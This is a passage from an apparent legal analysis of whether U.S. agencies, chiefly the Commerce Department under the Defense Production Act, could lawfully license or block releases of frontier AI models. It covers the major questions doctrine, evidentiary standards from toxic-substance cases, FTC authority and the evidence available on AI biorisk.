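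Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He agreed that the tariffs were a major question but thought Congress had clearly authorized them. President Nixon had put a 10% tariff on most imports in 1971, and the government had defended it under an earlier statute that also used the words "regulate … importation". A court upheld Nixon's tariff in 1975, two years before Congress put the same words in the new Act. Kavanaugh also found it strange that a president could ban every Chinese import but could not charge one dollar on any of them. This was his best textual argument. The majority's answer was that a tax differs in kind from a ban, whichever is harsher. (Thomas added in a separate dissent that Congress may hand its power over tariffs to the president.)

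### Gorsuch and Barrett on why clarity matters

Gorsuch and Barrett both joined Roberts, then argued with each other about what they had joined.

Gorsuch believes the Constitution itself justifies the demand for clarity. Congress holds all federal legislative power and officials act as its agents, so they should be able to show where Congress granted any extraordinary power they claim. He found the same idea in a 1786 English case about a company of knife makers. Parliament had given the company broad authority to regulate its members, and its officers seized some badly made forks. The court ruled that a power to confiscate property had to be granted expressly.

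Barrett thinks the doctrine is part of reading words in context. In the student-loan case, she gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park, most people would say she went beyond her instructions, even though the children had fun. Readers likewise expect Congress to make the biggest policy choices itself. But if a statute's most natural meaning does grant the power an agency claims, Barrett sees no basis for judges to reject that meaning just because they would prefer Congress to decide.

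Gorsuch replied that the babysitter example proves his point. The same trip might be fine if one parent had left the children with the other. It is excessive because the babysitter is using borrowed authority.

Gorsuch accounts for the earlier cases better, since it is hard to explain *Brown & Williamson* by saying that no ordinary reader would call nicotine a drug. Barrett's version requires less of Congress and lets an agency rely on more kinds of evidence. The Commerce Department could cite a statute's history to her, along with the government's past practice and what she calls "less obvious" clues. Gorsuch would require statutory language that specifically covered holding back a product.

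### Emergencies, foreign affairs and national security

In the tariff case, the government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected this argument in the student-loan case. Emergency powers also give presidents a reason to declare emergencies, and Roberts noted that dozens declared under the 1977 Act are still running, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

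Roberts treated foreign affairs more narrowly. He accepted that presidents have some constitutional powers of their own in this area and that Congress may want to give them flexibility. But the government had conceded that a president has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Whatever the rule for other powers, Roberts would not expect Congress to give up its tariff power through vague language.

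Kavanaugh would keep the doctrine out of foreign affairs altogether. He had made the case a year earlier in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, arguing that the doctrine doesn't reflect what Congress normally intends when it legislates on national security or foreign policy. In those fields, he says, Congress deliberately writes in broad terms because events are hard to predict. In the tariff case he cited two precedents:

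- In 1981, the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, while admitting that no statute specifically authorized it.
- In 2004, it held that a general authorization to use military force after the September 11 attacks covered the detention of an American captured with the Taliban, although Congress had not mentioned detention.

Gorsuch would ask instead whether the president has independent constitutional power over the subject. Presidents command the armed forces, so he would put the 2004 case in that category. Kavanaugh objects that lawyers have never agreed on what "independent" power means. Gorsuch reasonably objects that a foreign affairs exception would be hard to contain. The Court applied the doctrine to both climate change and COVID-19, which were international problems.

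The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) advises challengers that neither emergencies nor foreign affairs now exempt the government from the doctrine. This is sound on emergencies, because a majority took the same view in the student-loan case, but it goes too far on foreign affairs. Kavanaugh counted at most three justices who would apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, three who would make an exception, and three who reject the doctrine everywhere. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, also thinks Roberts left room for the doctrine's supporters to agree on an exception in a later case. The government could still lose under such an exception, since the three justices who reject the doctrine also voted against the tariffs.

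Kavanaugh's exception would probably not cover the example rule. He emphasized that tariffs fall on foreign goods, not American ones, but the rule would stop an American company from releasing its own model to American customers. The department would reply that the Defense Production Act is a national security statute and that mass-casualty attacks threaten national security. Kavanaugh's reference to "national security" gives that reply some support, but both of his precedents involved a foreign government or an armed enemy.

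The department would do worse under Gorsuch's test. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep a strike from cutting production. The Court held that he needed authority from Congress. Since even a war did not give Truman that power, a president would struggle to claim an inherent power to license software in peacetime.

The exception matters more for exports. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) applies Gorsuch's test to export controls and finds them easier to defend for chips with military uses than for civilian AI, which has a weak link to the president's own powers. It adds that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is more specific than the statute in the tariff case. Similar arguments would arise over the June 2026 export order against two Claude models. *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims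 New Power Over AI Models* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control laws, but *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found its legal basis plausible.

### Scoring the example rule

The table compares the example rule with a narrower one that requires only reports, like the rule the department proposed in 2024. It assumes that the department relies on Title I of the Defense Production Act for the example rule and on section 705, which grants the power to collect information, for the reporting rule.

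| Signal | Example rule | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and political significance | Very high | Probably low |
| New power in an old statute | Yes; the Act dates from 1950 | Partly; the reports are new, but industry surveys are not |
| Past readings by the government | Unhelpful | Mixed |
| Fit with the agency's expertise | Mixed | Good |
| Statutory language | A central provision, but general words | A direct grant of power to obtain information |

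The example rule would almost certainly count as major. It would let officials decide whether the industry's most valuable products reach the market, and a delay of a few months could use up much of a model's commercial life. Licensing is also politically contentious. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI in 2023, and Congress has not enacted one. A stalled proposal is weaker evidence than a bill that Congress votes down, but developers would certainly cite it.

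The department's biggest problem is that the rule uses Title I in a new way. Presidents have used Title I many times, but there is no well-known precedent for using it to keep a finished civilian product from customers because the product might be dangerous.

The government's recent statements would not help either. An executive order of June 2, 2026, said that nothing in the relevant section authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in a critique of the administration's AI policy by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. This disclaimer is less damaging than the FDA's old position on tobacco, because it concerned the order and did not say what existing statutes allow. But a department that imposed such a requirement soon afterward would still have to explain why.

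To show expertise, the department could point to its measurement scientists, its model testers and its administration of export controls. But it has much less experience deciding which domestic products are safe enough to sell, and other agencies know more about biological and chemical weapons. The department's best argument is the statutory language, because the power to allocate materials is central to the Act rather than ancillary to it, though "allocate" is an awkward word for a ban.

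Together, the signals point clearly against the rule. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the doctrine and other rules of administrative law will require Congress to pass new legislation before an agency can run an approval system for AI models. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) also judged in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need a new statute, although they considered the Defense Production Act one of the more promising existing laws for achieving part of it.

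The reporting rule does much better under the major questions doctrine. Preparing reports costs far less than holding back a model, and the company remains free to release it. The Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to national defense, and regular reports on safety tests would extend that practice. The objection that such tests have little to do with industrial capacity concerns the statute's ordinary meaning, so a court could probably settle it without the doctrine.

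The department could lose this advantage through careless drafting. If the rule required developers to wait 90 days after filing a report before releasing a model, or let officials reject a report as inadequate and stop the release, a judge could fairly treat it as a licensing rule. The informal pressure that Ball worried about could lead a judge to the same conclusion.

### Why better evidence of danger does not help

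An agency that lacks authority to regulate cannot gain it by producing stronger evidence. In *Brown & Williamson*, the Court accepted that the FDA had amply shown tobacco to be perhaps the most serious threat to public health in the United States. The FDA still lost, because the seriousness of a problem does not determine who has the power to deal with it. In the OSHA case, the government estimated that the vaccination rule would save more than 6,500 lives, but the majority replied that weighing those lives against the costs was not the Court's job.

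The FDA's evidence actually hurt its case. Under its statute, the agency would normally have to take a product off the market if it could not find the product safe for any use, and it had found tobacco extremely dangerous. But Congress had clearly chosen to keep tobacco legal. The more convincingly the FDA proved the danger, the harder it became to believe that Congress had put tobacco under that statute. (Congress gave the agency a separate power over tobacco in 2009.)

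Evidence that the stakes are vast can also count against an agency more directly. Government lawyers in the tariff case emphasized the trillions of dollars involved to show how badly the country needed the tariffs, and Roberts used their figures as evidence that the question was major. "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," he wrote. If the Commerce Department justified the example rule by saying that frontier AI will transform the whole economy and that this rule will decide how, developers would quote that statement in their brief as evidence that the rule raises a major question.

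In major questions cases, courts mostly consider what the government wants to control, how many people it would affect and what compliance would cost, rather than how large the danger is. A rule requiring five companies to report suspicious requests for help with pathogens would therefore address a potentially enormous harm without claiming a large regulatory power. The department should describe the danger honestly, because it will need the same evidence to show that the rule is reasonable, and it should keep the rule's burden as small as the danger allows.

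Evidence of danger can also help establish legal authority when Congress has made a power depend on a factual finding. For example, a president using the 1977 emergency Act must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Good intelligence about such a threat would help satisfy that condition, though the Act would still not cover domestic releases.

In the OSHA case, Justices Stephen Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan took the opposite view, citing the scale of the pandemic as a reason to read the agency's powers generously. They assumed that a Congress that passes a broad safety law wants officials to use it when a great danger appears, while the majority assumed that Congress would want to make so large a decision itself. Much of the argument over the doctrine is about which assumption is right, and neither side can prove its own from the text of the law.

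### Critics and defenders

Kagan, the doctrine's leading critic on the Court, argued in *West Virginia* that legislators often know they lack the expertise to regulate a technical subject and cannot foresee how it will change, so they deliberately give agencies broad powers. Judges who then demand more specific language, on her argument, override that choice. The same reasoning applies to AI. The Congress that passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 could not have mentioned frontier models, and a legislator writing today might have trouble describing the models of 2030. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* calls the doctrine "a shark in the water" that threatens any action on AI by Congress or the agencies. The doctrine is less of a threat to Congress, which can defeat a major questions challenge by stating the power clearly.

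Gorsuch calls the doctrine "pro-Congress" and worries about what happens when courts misread a statute. If a court mistakenly denies an agency some power, Congress can grant it with an ordinary majority and the president's signature, which most presidents will gladly give. If a court mistakenly grants the power, Congress usually needs two-thirds of both houses to take it back over a veto. Kavanaugh replies that Congress can also use its control of spending, among other tools. Gorsuch's point is still strong for AI licensing, because a president who could decide which models Americans may use would have unusual influence and little reason to give it up. The weakness in his argument is that a new statute may take years, and some of the harms the example rule aims to prevent would be irreversible.

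Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in The Regulatory Review in July 2026 that the tariff decision weakened the doctrine. Roberts and Kagan gave essentially the same reasons for reading the statute narrowly, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have ruled differently without the doctrine. Levin describes Barrett's support as "nominal at best", because she now presents the doctrine as ordinary interpretation. He doesn't expect the Court to abandon the doctrine openly, but he thinks it may matter less than people had assumed.

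Levin is right about the tariff case, where the doctrine changed nothing, but he may be reading too much into it for domestic regulation. The three dissenters rejected this use of the doctrine but defended the doctrine itself, and one of them, Kavanaugh, called himself a "strong proponent" of it. With Roberts and Gorsuch, that makes five justices who have demanded more than ordinary clarity from agencies making major domestic rules. Kagan told Gorsuch she "almost" regretted to inform him that she was not a convert. Dreeben doubts that she will become less sympathetic to agencies in more routine regulatory cases.

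The example rule is a domestic agency rule, so it is closer to the rules in the OSHA and EPA cases than to the tariffs. If the same nine justices heard a challenge to it, the department could lose all five of those votes on the doctrine alone and might lose Barrett's on the ordinary meaning of "allocate".

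## Proving that the danger is serious enough

Suppose Congress gave the Commerce Department clear power to hold back dangerous AI models. The department would then have to prove that the models it holds back are dangerous enough. The APA doesn't say how dangerous that is. It tells judges how closely to check an agency's finding, but the statute behind the rule determines what the agency has to find. Statutes on dangerous products and practices vary a great deal:

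| Statute | What the agency has to find |
|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, fuel additives (1970 text) | Emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare" |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | A limit is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | The product poses an "unreasonable risk of injury" |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | The chemical presents an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment" |
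| Federal Trade Commission Act | An unfair practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" |

The Defense Production Act has no comparable test for a dangerous product. Title I refers only to what is necessary or appropriate for the national defense, so the department would have to choose its own threshold, such as "serious help with mass-casualty attacks," and defend it. Developers would argue for the strictest tests they could find in older cases about chemicals and insulation.

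### What counts as substantial evidence

Courts apply the substantial evidence test to decisions made after formal hearings. They also apply it to ordinary rules when Congress writes the test into the statute, as it did for workplace limits, consumer products, toxic chemicals and the Federal Trade Commission's trade rules.

The leading modern account of substantial evidence is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, applied for disability benefits. A job expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that someone with his disabilities could do. Her numbers came partly from her own surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were in confidential client files. Biestek argued that such testimony could never be substantial evidence. Six justices disagreed, and Justice Elena Kagan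 wrote for them that the threshold is "not high." It requires only more than a scintilla of evidence, enough to satisfy a reasonable mind. A well-qualified expert who uses an accepted method and answers questions convincingly can meet it without producing her data, though a weaker expert might not.

If the Commerce Department's best tests were classified or belonged to a developer, *Biestek* might not justify withholding them. Biestek's lawyer could question the expert in person, at an informal hearing with loose rules of evidence. Companies commenting on a proposed rule usually can't question the agency's experts, which is one reason the D.C. Circuit makes agencies disclose their studies.

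Judges disagree about whether substantial evidence is a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. Scalia equated the two in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Board of Governors* (1984), a trade group's challenge to Federal Reserve decisions that let Citicorp sell data processing services. He reasoned that a factual judgment cannot be reasonable if no reasonable person would accept the evidence for it. He thought the tests differ mainly in where judges look for the evidence, since an agency that holds a formal hearing has to rely on that hearing's record.

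The EPA made a similar argument in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a Fifth Circuit asbestos case, and lost. The court noted that Congress had expressly replaced the usual APA test with substantial evidence in the chemicals statute, and it refused to treat the change as meaningless. Scalia's logic is stronger, but the Fifth Circuit is probably right that Congress wanted closer review. Companies could challenge the asbestos ban in any regional appeals court. If an AI statute included both the substantial evidence test and the same choice of court, developers would have a good reason to file in the Fifth Circuit.

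### Benzene and significant risk

OSHA limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million in 1971 and cut the limit to 1 in 1978. Nobody seriously disputed that benzene causes leukemia at high exposures, but OSHA had very little evidence about exposures of 10 parts or less. Its best evidence was a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers, three of whom died of leukemia, compared with an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 9 parts. Dow's researchers declined to call this proof, because the three had probably worked with other suspected carcinogens and no leukemia deaths had turned up among workers with much higher exposure.

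OSHA made up for the missing evidence with a general policy of presuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves otherwise, then setting the exposure limit as low as industry could manage without economic ruin. OSHA estimated that the new limit would cost $266 million in equipment and up to $205 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

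In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, read the statute to require a finding that workplaces were unsafe at the existing limit of 10 parts per million. He said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air. OSHA therefore had to find a significant risk at the existing limit that a lower one would reduce, and it had never done so. An industry witness had estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years, and OSHA rejected this estimate without offering its own.

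Stevens left it to OSHA to decide what counts as significant, but gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor killed one person in a thousand, a reasonable person might well call that risk significant. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

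Only two other justices joined this part of Stevens's opinion, which also contains both examples. Lower courts and agencies have relied on it anyway.

The example rule looks uncomfortably like OSHA's cancer policy, because it presumes that every model above the threshold is dangerous until testing shows otherwise. Stevens noted that Congress has sometimes made companies prove a substance is safe, and he took the absence of such a requirement in the workplace statute as a sign that OSHA had to prove the danger. The Defense Production Act doesn't shift the burden to companies either, though a statute requiring premarket approval would.

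### The formaldehyde ban

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools after a six-year investigation. The foam releases formaldehyde gas, and the commission concluded that it posed an unreasonable risk of cancer and irritation.

The commission based its estimate of the cancer risk on how much gas people breathed and how dangerous the gas was. Its exposure data came from measurements in 1,164 insulated homes, where the gas averaged 0.08 parts per million over nine years. Its evidence of the danger came from one experiment, in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million and 103 developed nasal cancer within two years. A computer model extrapolated from the rats to the residents and put the added cancer risk between zero and 51 in a million.

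In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit threw out the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. Of the 1,164 homes the Commission used to estimate formaldehyde exposure, 827 belonged to people who had complained, so they were a poor guide to the average home. The judges also thought a single experiment on rats could not support so exact an estimate of cancer risk: "To make precise estimates, precise data are required."

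The manufacturers had no conclusive evidence either. They cited 11 studies, covering 10,000 workers in all, that found no significant increase in cancer. The judges replied that such studies would probably miss a risk of one in 20,000.

The court was less convincing when it said that 20 more or 20 fewer sick rats would have changed the estimate drastically. That difference would move the share with cancer from 43% to about 51% or 35%, and chance alone would seldom produce so large a change in a group of 240. The bigger uncertainty was whether anyone can extrapolate from rats breathing 14 parts per million to people breathing less than 0.1 parts per million. Rats given the two lower doses in the same experiment had no statistically significant increase in cancer.

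The judges rejected the irritation finding because it was too vague. The commission had investigated 350 homes where people reported coughs, headaches and nausea, and the judges agreed that these complaints pointed to a real problem. But complaints don't show how often a problem occurs. An agency applying an "unreasonable risk" test therefore needs at least a rough estimate of likelihood, based on representative data, and it shouldn't claim more precision than the data support.

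The commission lifted the ban when the Solicitor General declined to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, he assured the commission that he did not disagree with the merit of the ban.

### The asbestos ban and the least burdensome alternative

The EPA worked on asbestos for ten years, and an expert panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the agency banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million a life.

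The Fifth Circuit looked at the products separately, and some of those figures were much worse. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. Banning roof shingles would cost at least $23 million and save a third of one statistical life. Brakes and similar products accounted for most of the benefits, and the judges found the EPA's evidence there impressive. They sent that part back too, because the EPA had not studied whether cars designed for asbestos brakes would crash more often with substitutes. (How agencies put a money value on lives is a separate subject.)

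The main defect was legal. The Toxic Substances Control Act directed the EPA to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately, and listed options from warning labels to a total ban. The EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation under the Act. The judges wanted it to start with the mildest option and work upward, estimating costs and benefits for each. An agency that chose a ban would have the heaviest burden of proof, because it had to show that no milder option would protect people adequately.

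The EPA had also promised waivers for companies that could find no substitute. The judges said this didn't lighten the agency's burden, because a company seeking a waiver would have to prove its own case. The Commerce Department could expect the same answer if it defended the example rule by saying that a safe model will pass the tests.

The department would face several of the EPA's other problems. It would have to explain why it could not rely on safeguards, incident reports or access limited to vetted users. It would also have to answer any evidence developers submitted that customers who couldn't get an American model would switch to a foreign one with weaker safeguards. But the judges did let the EPA ban uses of asbestos that nobody had invented yet, because the Act covered chemicals that "will present" a risk. If a statute on AI had similar wording, an agency could regulate models that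 nobody has trained yet.

Rothschild (2024) recounts that the EPA stopped using its power to ban chemicals after this defeat, and that people long regarded the statute as a dead letter. In 2016 Congress amended the statute, deleting "least burdensome" and telling the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. The EPA must still consider costs and alternatives when it chooses how to reduce the risk. In 2024 it used the amended law to ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported into the United States.

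But Congress kept the substantial evidence test, so a court can still object to poor exposure data. The 2016 text would be a good model if Congress wanted to let an AI agency ban a product without first ruling out every milder measure.

### Acting before anyone proves harm

In the early 1970s, about 90% of American gasoline contained lead. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in steps over five years. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations, but nobody had proved that lead from car exhaust was making people ill. People also absorb lead from food, and some young children eat old lead paint. Once lead is in the blood, nobody can tell which source it came from.

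In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit rejected, five to four, manufacturers' argument that the words "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright observed that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of a terrible harm can count as much as a large chance of a lesser one.

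Wright relied on a case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. The evidence that swallowing the waste caused cancer was inconclusive, but another appeals court had let the government act because cancer is so serious. That court gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping. Wright considered the lead case easier because the EPA had found a "significant" risk from lead and was also phasing it down gradually.

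Because animal experiments, population surveys and clinical research each have gaps, Wright did not require one decisive study. An agency may rely on many inconclusive results that point the same way, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". The EPA could also consider lead from exhaust together with lead from every other source. Wright compared the manufacturers' approach of considering exhaust alone to measuring the effect of only the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose.

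In 1977 Congress endorsed this approach by rewriting the standard to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. Wright deferred heavily to the EPA's reading of the statute, which judges no longer do after *Loper Bright*, but he also concluded that the reading was correct. An agency could still use his argument from the ordinary meaning of "endanger" today.

A statute with this wording would suit frontier AI better than one about unreasonable risk, because the worst outcomes are improbable but extremely severe. But Wright's approach has no obvious minimum probability. If the possible harm is human extinction, almost any probability might be enough, and an agency could then regulate nearly anything. Stevens's one-in-a-billion example suggests that some risks are too small to count, and a court worried about the agency's power would probably insist on a minimum.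 Congress could avoid this dispute by requiring a credible route to harm as well as a severe outcome.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can establish

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company misled consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but it doesn't have to prove injury.

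In an unfairness case, the Federal Trade Commission has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The commission has long said that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial.

A legal standard that requires harm to be "likely" makes it harder to regulate against improbable catastrophes. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission ruled against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had let records of about 9,300 patients leak onto a file-sharing network, although the commission had no evidence that anyone had misused them. It argued that a practice can be likely to cause injury when the possible harm is large, even if its probability is low. The Eleventh Circuit doubted this when it suspended the order later that year, saying that "likely"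 does not cover something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the court threw out the order because its terms were too vague, without settling the question. A 1% chance of a disaster might well be a danger under *Ethyl*, but it would be hard to call that disaster likely.

To issue a trade rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, the FTC must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", based on its own past orders or other information showing a widespread pattern. It must also offer an informal hearing, which can include cross-examination on disputed facts, and publish a statement on how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and the rule's economic effects. A court can then strike down the rule for lack of substantial evidence. This procedure is better suited to a sales trick used by hundreds of companies than to a testing decision made by a handful of AI developers.

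In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

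These demands are not evidence that either company broke the law. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision about the Morton Salt company, an agency can investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. But if the documents show that a company told customers a safeguard worked when its own tests had found that it didn't, the FTC might have a good deception case. Records of incidents could also help prove injuries that have already happened.

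The investigation is much less likely to establish that a model will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, and no finding would give the FTC power to license models. The Commerce Department also could not simply add the documents to its own public record, because federal law restricts what the FTC may disclose.

### Evidence about frontier models

No AI model has yet caused a mass-casualty attack, so the Commerce Department would have to rely on indirect evidence.

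Capability evaluations are the easiest evidence to obtain. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked models and expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, while the experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. This is good evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge, but it doesn't show that a novice could use the answers to make a virus.

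Developers' own precautions also help the department's case. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The department could cite these decisions as signs of reasonable concern under *Ethyl*, but they are weaker evidence under the Benzene test because being unable to rule out a danger is close to the presumption that OSHA relied on.

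Controlled studies of novices address the gap between having knowledge and being able to use it. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had small groups of people spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The participants wrote plans but did no laboratory work.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a more realistic trial in 2025 and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks similar to the steps in building a virus. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those using only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI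 multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62.

Developers would quote the 5.2% and 6.6%. The department could reply that these percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, just as the formaldehyde studies could have missed a small cancer risk. It could add that models have improved a lot since mid-2025. Both replies are sound, but they show only that the trial doesn't prove safety. To find a significant risk, the department would need a larger trial with current models, or several other kinds of evidence that agree. It should also test models with the safeguards they would have on release, unless the developer plans to publish the weights, since users may then be able to remove the safeguards.

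Published incidents prove that people misuse models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. It estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. An agency could use this report to support a finding about cyberattacks, but it is weak evidence about pathogens. Like the complaint homes in the formaldehyde case, published incidents don't show how common the problem is. They also don't show how much harm the attackers would have done without AI.

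Expert forecasts can supply the missing probability. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute found that o3 already had.

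The legal significance of these numbers depends heavily on how a court measures risk. An extra 1.2 percentage points a year means at least 1,200 expected deaths annually, but across the world's population that is about 0.15 deaths per million people a year, far below the one-in-a-thousand risk in Stevens's example. The department should present the total and explain why a sudden epidemic is worse than the same number of deaths scattered over many years. Developers would point out that the surveyed experts' estimate fell to 0.4% with mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on models. This suggests that measures milder than a ban on release might remove most of the added risk.

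The table shows how far each kind of evidence would support the main statutory findings:

| Evidence | "Endanger" | "Significant" or "unreasonable" risk | "Likely" substantial injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Good support | Partial; shows knowledge but not use | Weak |
| Studies of novices | Useful even if inconclusive | Potentially the best evidence, if large and current | Weak unless the effect is large |
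| Incidents | Good for the kind of harm that occurred | Good for cyberattacks, poor for pathogens | The best evidence, for harm that has occurred |
| Expert forecasts | Good if the experts explain their reasoning | Helpful on likelihood, but open to attack as guesswork | Poor for improbable disasters |

The example rule's computation threshold is a further weakness. OSHA lost its benzene case because it had strong evidence about high doses but regulated low ones. Similarly, alarming results from the best models don't show that every model above the threshold is dangerous. A very large model trained only on weather data might cross it and be useless for work on viruses. The department could reduce this problem by testing models above and below a proposed threshold before adopting it. It could also use the threshold only to decide which models to test, and block a release only when the tests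 show serious help. Every ban would then rest on evidence about the model being banned, but a dangerous model could be released whenever its tests were inconclusive.

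## Justifying the choice when the science is uncertain

Even with good evidence that frontier models are dangerous, the Commerce Department could defend the example rule only by explaining why it chose this restriction and this computation threshold while experts still disagree about the risk. Courts check such explanations through arbitrary-and-capricious review, for which the leading case concerns seat belts.

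### Four failings and a seat-belt rule

Federal rules issued in 1967 required seat belts in every new American car, but too few people wore them. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to add passive restraints, which work without the passenger doing anything. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic belts attached to the door. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags.

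By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of their cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. NHTSA cancelled the requirement after deciding that it might achieve very little for its cost of about $1 billion, and insurers sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against NHTSA in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Justice Byron White's opinion named four failings that would normally make a rule arbitrary. The Court found only two of them in NHTSA's decision, so two of the seat-belt examples below are hypothetical.

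| Failing | Seat-belt example | How it could arise with the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider | Hypothetical: cancelling the requirement only to raise carmakers' profits | The department picks a threshold that spares a favored company |
| Entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem | NHTSA never discussed requiring airbags alone | The department never discusses small models that perform as well as large ones |
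| Giving an explanation that runs counter to the evidence | NHTSA expected non-detachable belts to anger the public, though the record pointed the other way | The department calls models below the threshold harmless after its testers found a dangerous one |
| Giving an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference in view or expertise | Hypothetical: claiming that seat belts save no lives | The department claims that no safeguard could ever make a model less dangerous |

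All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not justified its decision not to require airbags. The agency still considered airbags effective, so if people were going to detach their belts, the obvious response was to require airbags instead. NHTSA's explanation did not mention that option. Lawyers offered reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made it.

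### Deciding without proof

The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-point rise in belt use, and the requirement needed a rise of about 13 points to justify its cost. Surveys had found much larger differences, with belt use at 84% in Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts and 34% in those with manual belts. In 1980 Chevrolet Chevettes, the figures were 70% and 31%. NHTSA discounted these surveys because the buyers were unusual and because many of the cars would not start until the belt was fastened.

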